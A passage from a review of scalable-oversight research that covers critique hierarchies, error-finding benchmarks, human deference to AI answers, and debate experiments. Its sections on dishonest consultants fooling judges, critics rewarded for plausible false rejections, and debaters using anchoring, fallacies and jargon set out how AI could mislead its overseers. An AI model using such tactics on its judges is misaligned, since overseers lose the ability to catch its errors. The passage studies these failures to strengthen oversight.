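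They first tested this with people only. The 32 participants, all with university degrees, answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, compared other participants' answers, or compared those comparisons. Each level uses more people's work than the one before, so the researchers also calculated how accurate a majority vote would be with similar total effort.

| Exam | One answer | Vote of answers | One critique | Vote of critiques | Critique of critiques |
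|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

A critique of critiques was always more accurate than a single answer, but much of that improvement came from combining several people's work. Compared with the better of the two votes, its advantage ranged from zero in Chinese to four percentage points in mathematics. Each exam had 64 questions, so four points equals between two and three questions. A third level, tested only in English and mathematics, beat the best vote by similar amounts. These results modestly support the idea that judging gets easier, but the participants were all trying to give the right answer.

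The researchers then had people judge the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder exams. Both models were more accurate than the participants were on their own.

| Exam and model | Person alone | After reading answers | After reading critiques too | After reading critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
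| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the model's answers improved people's accuracy by far the most. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases, but adding critiques of those critiques made people less accurate in three of the four.

In ten of the twelve comparisons, people's answers were more accurate than the model's most recent attempts. Across all twelve, they were more accurate by about four points on average. This is some evidence that people weren't just deferring to the model. But Wen, Lou and colleagues had removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the advantage might not hold on an ordinary mix of questions. The models also weren't trying to mislead anyone.

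Results were much weaker when AI models were the only judges. On most tasks, models struggled to improve their answers by criticising them, and further levels of criticism didn't change this. When Qwen2.5-14B compared a right answer with a wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. It kept the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, but found it only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. It mostly accepted whatever the two answers agreed on instead of checking them.

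These were small models from 2024 that had not been trained specifically as critics. Training can help. Later in 2025, *Critique-RL* found that a trained critic with 7 billion parameters improved the answers of a model with 72 billion, though by less than it improved those of smaller models. That experiment scored the critic without human readers, so it didn't measure whether people would find the critiques easier to judge.

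### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can correctly reject an answer and still misidentify what is wrong with it. Researchers who record only the verdict will count this as a success. *RealCritic* (2025) gives an example in which an earlier benchmark rated a poor critique as good because the critique's verdict was correct.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets in which experts recorded what was wrong with each flawed solution, so that researchers can check the explanation too. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Some of the flaws are mistakes that GPT-4 made on difficult medical questions, and others are deliberate. For the science questions, experts, most with PhDs, revised false solutions to try to fool non-experts who had time to search the internet.

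Even experts found it hard to answer reliably. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. The researchers excluded 97 of the 319 questions from their main results because neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer to them.

In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested newer models. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling whether a solution to a science question was sound, but worse at identifying the error. The best model on each task identified the following shares of errors:

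| Material the model had to check | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most relevant to critics. It includes arguments that correctly conclude that a program is faulty but cite the wrong bug. A judge who accepts such an argument still judges the program correctly, so a study that counts only correct decisions would miss the error. But if the judge's approval is also the critic's reward, training will reinforce the false explanation.

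The human figures are rough, since the medical figure comes from a single clinician and experts often disagreed about faulty arguments. Another AI model decided whether each explanation matched the experts' description. The results show how well models can find errors, but not how much they can help people, because nobody in these tests had a model's critique when judging an answer.

### Short outputs, isolated flaws and a generator that doesn't adapt

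Saunders and colleagues used summaries that were at most a paragraph long. The programs in CriticGPT's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code, and 95% were shorter than about 660 tokens. CriticGPT couldn't look through other files in a project, and McAleese and colleagues didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines. AI code reviewers in everyday use review much larger changes, and a person may need far longer to check the problems they report.

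Researchers know where planted flaws are, but these flaws may not resemble the mistakes a model would make. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. After training on the planted bugs, CriticGPT tended not to mention kinds of error that were rare among them.

A planted flaw can also be easier to find than a natural one, because it is usually a single change to otherwise sound work. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine-learning research designs that differed by one planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on the order of the two designs. They also favoured specific, conventional-looking procedures even when those contained the flaw. A real research plan may have several interacting problems, and there is no sound version to compare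 it with.

Neither OpenAI experiment trained a generator against its critic. The closest substitute was the contractors who planted bugs. They looked for bugs the critic sometimes missed, which made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to find. A generator in training could make many more attempts to get bugs past the critic. Some later experiments trained generators and critics together, but with a weaker model as the judge instead of a person.

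McAleese and colleagues would have liked to train one model on feedback from people who had a critic's help and another on feedback from people who didn't, then see which wrote better code. They considered this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs would produce a better model. They note that this assumption could be false if the critic introduces consistent errors of its own.

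## Experiments on evaluators' deference to the AI they are checking

People who check an AI system's work usually have some idea of how good the system is. If they know it is usually right, they may accept answers they would otherwise question. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. Either could lead a judge to miss a flaw, or to dismiss a critic's correct objection to it.

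*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

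### What a balanced test hides

The usual consultancy experiment, in which the AI is wrong half of the time, gives the judge no reason to trust it.

Suppose a judge notices an oddity in an answer that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. In a balanced test, where half the answers are wrong, this answer is 67% likely to be wrong, so the judge rejects it. If the judge knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, an answer with the same oddity is 60% likely to be right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the answer is about 90% likely to be right. The judge should accept the answer in both of these cases, even though some answers accepted this way will be wrong.

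Balanced tests can overestimate how many errors people would catch in practice, even if those people reason perfectly. Automation bias and confirmation bias would make the overestimate larger.

Hiding the AI's answer from the judge may not help, because the judge can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy". In their example, someone has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. They know its claim before any debate or critique begins, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things.

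### Two experiments with a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, and the model answered 75% of them correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, exactly one of which GPT-3.5 had got wrong. They gave their own estimate, chatted with the model and then gave a final answer, without using any other source. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

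| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The two arguments made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy. Participants as a whole did significantly worse than if they had always agreed with the model. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. The comparison on the model's wrong answers was unplanned, so it needs replication.

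Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

Across both groups, participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model was wrong, a catch rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, a false-alarm rate of about 18%. With a model that is right 75% of the time, people do better than they would by always accepting its answers only if their catch rate is more than three times their false-alarm rate, and here it was only about twice as high.

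In 20 of the 72 catches, the participant could have been right just by agreeing with GPT-3.5, because it gave the right answer during the chat after giving the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its responses. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent liar or a model whose mistakes are consistent.

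The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and usually earned $17.50 per question. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the suggestions included looking up the exact meanings of the two words that distinguished the options.

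The group with research questions got 73% right and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten more people, who did the same research without seeing any AI output, also got 73% right. Two of those ten did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others did worse than nearly all of them, so a group this small is weak evidence about whether seeing the answers lowered people's accuracy.

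After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many took a lack of contradictory evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A person who looks for an error and finds none can reasonably become a little more confident. But good research will sometimes uncover the error, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In this experiment it rose, which is good evidence of confirmation bias. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and online sources may have been misleading about some of those.

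Many of the research questions were also unhelpful. According to the version published in 2026, experts who reviewed the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was still only 55% for questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People who followed the list conscientiously could therefore spend most of their 20 minutes on details unrelated to the error.

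Offering bonuses didn't solve the problem. In the first experiment, telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no measurable difference. In the second, the last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each of up to 45 correct answers, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only two simple protocols with lay judges, and that the results show little about scalable oversight in general. But they knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had done better than the more realistic comparison, where a leading model chooses which answer to defend.

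### Good teamwork without catching errors

These results seem to conflict with Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, in which people chatting with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of the transcripts suggests that people may have done better by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, without catching its errors.

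On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one. They did best when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Longer conversations went with worse answers, which is the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model were what made people accurate.

Suppose someone who follows this strategy knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. The model gets 26 of those 40 right, and 40 of the other 60, so it scores 66 alone. Together they score 80, because the person supplies the 14 answers that the model got wrong. Now suppose that a better model gets 38 of the 40 right and 50 of the 60. It scores 88 alone and 90 with the person's help, so the person now adds only two correct answers instead of 14.

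The number of messages is only indirect evidence that people worked this way, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard and would get more of those wrong anyway. Working this way also can't explain the gains on the story questions, where participants couldn't already know the answers and the length of the conversation made no difference. On that task, people may have contributed something other than knowledge.

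### Corrections that disappear when people get help

A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), examined how help affects the corrections people would have made by themselves. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. For some items, they decided whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other items tested factual knowledge, reasoning or the ability to predict which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

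The researchers compared these answers with those of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used three main measures:

| Measure | Definition | Unaided people compared with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Share of all items that people get right and the model gets wrong | 12.7% |
| Risk | Share of all items that people get wrong and the model gets right | 15.5% |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong | Share of the model's wrong items that people get right | 36.7% |

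The opportunity is the share of items the model gets wrong multiplied by people's accuracy on those items. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and people were right on 36.7% of those, so the opportunity was 12.7% of all items. Unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

The first kind of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. The list was in random order and didn't include Sonnet's confidence. For the second kind, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. In practice it left few, suggesting answers to 96% of the smaller questions for a set of questions about different cultures.

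Overall accuracy hardly changed. It went from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with smaller questions. But people's accuracy on items that the models got wrong fell sharply, from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Converted into numbers of items and rounded to the nearest ten, the results look like this:

| | Model right, people right | Model wrong, people right | All items people got right |
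|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet, unaided | 1,970 | 500 | 2,470 |
| Compared with Sonnet, with candidate answers | 2,160 | 280 | 2,440 |
| Compared with Gemini, unaided | 1,950 | 520 | 2,470 |
| Compared with Gemini, with smaller questions | 2,240 | 320 | 2,550 |

When people saw candidate answers, they corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors and agreed with about 190 more of its right answers. The two changes nearly cancel out in the overall score, but the lost corrections matter more for oversight, because the 190 answers were already right before anyone checked them.

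For example, in one item a user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the assistant picked one that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. The correct verdict was that this reply was deceptive, and all three unaided people said so. The list of candidates included that verdict and an argument that the assistant had truthfully admitted it didn't know. Two of the three people who saw the list chose the wrong answer.

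On the deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right one. The participants couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply following its ranking. More likely, the justification for the wrong answer was more convincing.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused these changes. They collected the data for each condition in separate rounds, and it isn't clear from their records that they assigned people at random. The help was also sometimes worse than the model's own answers. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it produced candidates, and people's accuracy fell by 26 points. That loss of about 80 items is larger than the overall decline with candidate answers, so we can't infer much about this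 kind of help in general from the small overall drop from 62.5% to 61.7%. The difference in search access doesn't explain why people corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors, since Sonnet answered most of those factual questions correctly when it could search.

The researchers also tried combining the human and AI answers afterwards, for example by using whichever was more confident. Across 260 combinations of data and methods, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Choosing the more confident answer also keeps the model's answer when the model is confidently wrong, which is when people are most needed.

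### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing deference is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This makes them examine the evidence themselves, and they can then use the AI's answer to revise their view rather than as a starting point.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy to 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own. The others gave their own verdict first and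 could change it after seeing the AI's.

Judging each recording before seeing the AI's verdict didn't protect people from deferring to the AI's mistakes. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Their initial verdicts had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so the people who judged first were giving up right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

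Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants' confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI.

Changing one's mind can be reasonable in this situation. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the AI is eight times as likely to be right, even if the physician formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. The mistake was to keep relying on the 96% figure after the system had stopped working, and people can't detect that failure just by judging first.

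The experiment was small, and the failure was extreme. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heartbeat as an extra warning sign, so the results for those recordings may partly reflect confusion. But Recchia and colleagues also asked all their participants for an initial estimate, and those participants still deferred. Few of them knew much about the subject, so they had little basis for sticking to their own estimates.

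Another remedy is to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI output with the help of an AI assistant. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. This remedy addresses the physicians' problem more directly, because people can't adopt a conclusion they haven't seen. But they need evidence they can interpret, which they may not have for a long proof or a large program.

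Deference isn't inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA in real medical consultations. The researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without its help and could not tell them apart. This suggests the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed the chatbot's errors, since the notes would also look the same if they had ignored it.

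### What should carry over to an adversarial critic

An adversarial critic would identify a particular flaw and argue that the judge should reject the answer. None of the help in these experiments came from such a critic. Sonnet's list presented wrong and right answers side by side, Gemini mostly gave people its own work to approve, and GPT-4's research questions showed people where to look without claiming that anything was wrong.

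A critic that has found the flaw should help with the problem in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, where people searched, found no contradiction and became more confident, because it shows them the contradiction. The closest thing to a critic in any of these experiments was the pair of opposing arguments in their first experiment, which made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

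People who trust the generator should be more skeptical of a critic's objections to its output. If they know the generator is right 95% of the time, they have good reason to doubt an objection they can't check, especially from a critic that objects to everything. The critic therefore has to give them something they can verify, as CriticGPT did when it suggested that a similarly named folder would get past the file function's security check.

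People could also make fewer corrections of their own when they have a critic, as they did with Sonnet's candidate answers. Someone busy checking a critic's objection may not look for other flaws, and may take a failed objection as a sign that the answer is sound. Suppose that unaided people catch 37% of wrong answers, and that with a critic they catch 80% of those where the critic identifies the real flaw. If they catch only 21% of the others, as they did with Sonnet's candidate answers, the critic has to identify the flaw in about 27% of wrong answers for people to do as well as they would unaided. If it identifies the flaw in half of them, people catch about 50%, instead of the 58% they would catch if they still caught 37% of the others.

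A critic is also more likely to miss errors that it would have made itself. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same items, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and the models. A critic may therefore miss many errors that people would catch if they kept looking.

Finally, people may defer to the critic instead of the generator. People who saw Sonnet's candidates often chose a wrong answer because its justification was plausible. A critic rewarded for rejections would learn to write plausible justifications for rejecting good work. With its help, people could catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. To detect this, an experiment would have to use a generator that is usually right, tell people so, and report separately how they judge its right and wrong answers.

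## Experiments with people judging debates between models

In most debate experiments, one debater defends a right answer and the other a wrong one, so judges start with no reason to favour either. The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, knew that the model was usually right.

### Debates about stories the judge couldn't read

The first results came in 2022, when Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people on hard reading-comprehension questions. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not make judges more accurate.

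In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates. The questions were about science-fiction stories averaging about 6,300 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two answers and whatever the debaters wrote. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

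Most of the debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

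When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Those who consulted it were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It also quoted less useful evidence than people did and often repeated itself.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then reported a clear benefit with models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of it picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. The debates had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and software again verified the quotations. The 21 judges had completed training and a selection test.

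| Debaters | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Without any help, people answered 60% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and were right in 94% of those. They must have been right in about 77% of the rest.

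The finding in the title of Khan and colleagues' paper, that judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive, comes from debates with model judges. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by ranking 20 versions of the debaters by how often they won. In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. The likely explanation is that persuasive skill helps a debater more when it is defending the right answer, because there is better evidence to find. The study tested people with only one strength of debater, so it didn't show that the trend holds for human judges.

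Michael and colleagues suggested a similar trend with human judges. Their judges were more accurate after debates between humans than after debates between copies of GPT-4, but less accurate after consultancy with a human than with GPT-4. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides skill.

Both teams also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments for the right answer were the most common cause. More capable debaters might fix this, but they would be better at defending wrong answers too.

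### Why verified quotations make judging easier

Suppose the question is why a pilot turned back. One debater says the engine failed, and the other says the crew rebelled. If the first debater quotes a sentence in which the engine stops, the judge knows this happened in the story. The second debater can argue about what the sentence means, but can't invent a quotation about a rebellion. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

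Some real oversight tasks allow a software check, such as the quick test that exposes the hole in the "/safedir" function, but no software can certify that a research plan is sound.

The judges in these experiments also lacked only information, not the ability to understand it. People who could read the stories without a time limit answered 89% of such questions correctly. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debaters revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story. A few well-chosen sentences can make up for not having read a story, but they may not help a judge who can't follow the reasoning in a proof.

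Judges had no opinions about these fictional events either. In 91% of the debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge's initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test whether debate works when judges have strong prior views or cognitive biases.

These results also don't show that judging debates is more accurate than accepting a model's answer, because the consultant was right only half of the time by design. On a larger set of similar questions, a model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Accepting such a model's answer would probably have been more accurate than judging the debates, as long as the model was trying to answer correctly.

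### Debates about facts that people may already have wrong

Carro and colleagues' experiment from October 2026 removed the hidden text and took prior beliefs into account. Its 507 participants were non-experts recruited online. The questions covered ten technical topics:

- supersonic aircraft
- printing human organs
- nuclear fusion
- quantum computers
- civilian spaceflight
- mirror-image biological molecules
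- lab-grown embryo models
- exascale supercomputers
- images of black holes
- planets around other stars

Each participant first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example that people had or had not developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Where necessary, the researchers adjusted the groups so that about half of each group believed the false statement. Participants then chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false statement was that the United States had funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

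They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the example, one debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and no software verified the debaters' claims.

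Another group had a consultancy session with a single copy of the model. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – |

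The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Consultancy didn't make people more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. After debate it rose from 58 to 68.

### Is 57.6% better than guessing?

With two options, guessing is right 50% of the time. After the debate, 53 of 92 people were right. If all 92 had guessed, the chance of at least 53 being right would be about one in eleven, so this result by itself doesn't show that people who have read a debate do better than guessing.

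The debate group also started unusually low, at 41.3%. If that was bad luck, guessing again would have moved it back towards 50% even without the debate. But guessing doesn't easily explain why 35% of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. In the consultancy group, the two rates were about equal, at 41% and 44%.

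The main comparison leaves out two other groups, totalling 232 people, who read the same kind of debate before taking part in a discussion. If we include their answers from before the discussion, 324 people judged a debate, and their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Guessing would produce a result that high only about one time in a thousand, so the benefit is probably real, but people still got about two in five of these questions wrong.

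People who started with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% accuracy, while those who started with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. The larger gain is encouraging because confirmation bias could have led people with the false belief to dismiss the honest debater, but they were still wrong more often than right. Carro and colleagues warn that this group had more room to improve, and neither change was statistically significant.

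The evidence that debate corrected broader beliefs is weaker. Someone who had read the debate about American policy might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4% of these related questions correctly, which is not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because this figure is close to the 57.6% on the original questions. But the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the debates may or may not have changed beliefs beyond the question under debate.

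The comparison with consultancy is also not decisive. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. Accuracy improved by about 19 points more with debate, which is harder to attribute to chance, but about ten of those points come from the debate group's lower starting accuracy.

Accepting a model's answer is again a hard baseline to beat. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before seeing a debate, so anyone who accepted its answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. This doesn't make debate useless, because it is intended for situations in which nobody can count on an honest answer. But it does mean that Carro and colleagues showed an improvement over people's own beliefs, not over asking a model that has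 no incentive to lie.

The task may have been unusually hard for the dishonest side. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement, so the dishonest one had to imply that supersonic passenger aircraft had never worked, which anyone who remembered Concorde could immediately reject. The task was also hard for judges, who couldn't check claims they didn't already know about. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them, and acknowledge that the questions don't involve the long chains of reasoning for which oversight is most needed.

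Carro and colleagues also compare their results with a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which tested how prior beliefs affect people judging debates about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges improved more in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but they started with lower accuracy.

### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether small juries do better than individuals, as they should if jurors make different mistakes.

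The researchers created the votes afterwards by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, rather than running a separate experiment. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest of any method they tried with people. Unlike the 57.6% for individuals, this is clearly better than chance.

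Most of the improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. Weighting votes by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct, too few to show that it works better than a simple majority.

The beliefs a group's members started with mattered much more. Most members began with the true general belief in half of the groups and with the false one in the other half.

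| Groups of three, weighted by confidence | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Most members began with the true belief | 72% | 86% |
| Most members began with the false belief | 19% | 44% |

The 65.3% is the average of 86% and 44%, so it depends on having equal numbers of each kind of group. If most people in a population share a misconception, most randomly chosen juries will be of the second kind, and groups of that kind were still wrong more than half of the time.

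Discussion didn't help people judge the debates more accurately. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes while one of the researchers coordinated. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, each told to defend one of the statements, so this format was close to another round of debate. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence rose too.

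### Arguments designed to exploit biases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, tested what happens when one debater exploits particular weaknesses in human judgement. Carro and colleagues' debaters tried to win, but nobody had instructed them to do this. The debates were about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. The 369 participants each read one debate, but not the story, and decided who was guilty. They earned an extra $0.50 if they were right.

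In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The thief is Fiona, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. Another guest, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. The debater accusing Fiona could point to the heel marks, and the debater accusing the colonel could point to his pockets. Both debaters had to stick to facts from the story.

The researchers first created an ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes the other.

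| Tactic | What the debater did | Estimated shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact and measured all later evidence against it | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty form of argument, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Gave an additional reason, with more facts and explanation | 11.1 points |

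Taken together, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect by itself, so the experiment can't show which works best, or that each of them works.

The verbosity result is also hard to interpret as a bias, because the longer argument contained a real additional reason and the facts to support it. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

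The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for tactics on the true and false sides, but its other figures make it possible to estimate.

| Debate | Judges | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 72 | about 51% |
| Tactic on the true side | about 150 | about 60% |
| Tactic on the false side | about 150 | about 43% |

Average accuracy was about 51% with or without a tactic, because the tactics pushed judges toward the correct answer as often as away from it. The damage is visible only when these two cases are separated.

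### What judges noticed and how they reasoned

Among people who judged a debate in which one debater used a tactic, 59% sided with that debater. Of everyone who judged such a debate, 196 gave a reason for their verdict that the researchers could classify, and 121 of those 196 (62%) sided with the debater who used the tactic. The share was similar for most kinds of reasoning: 69% among people who relied on physical evidence, 67% among those who considered which suspect had the opportunity, and 62% among those who relied on a suspect's behaviour. The exception was people who pointed to an inconsistency, but there were only eight of them, two of whom sided with that debater.

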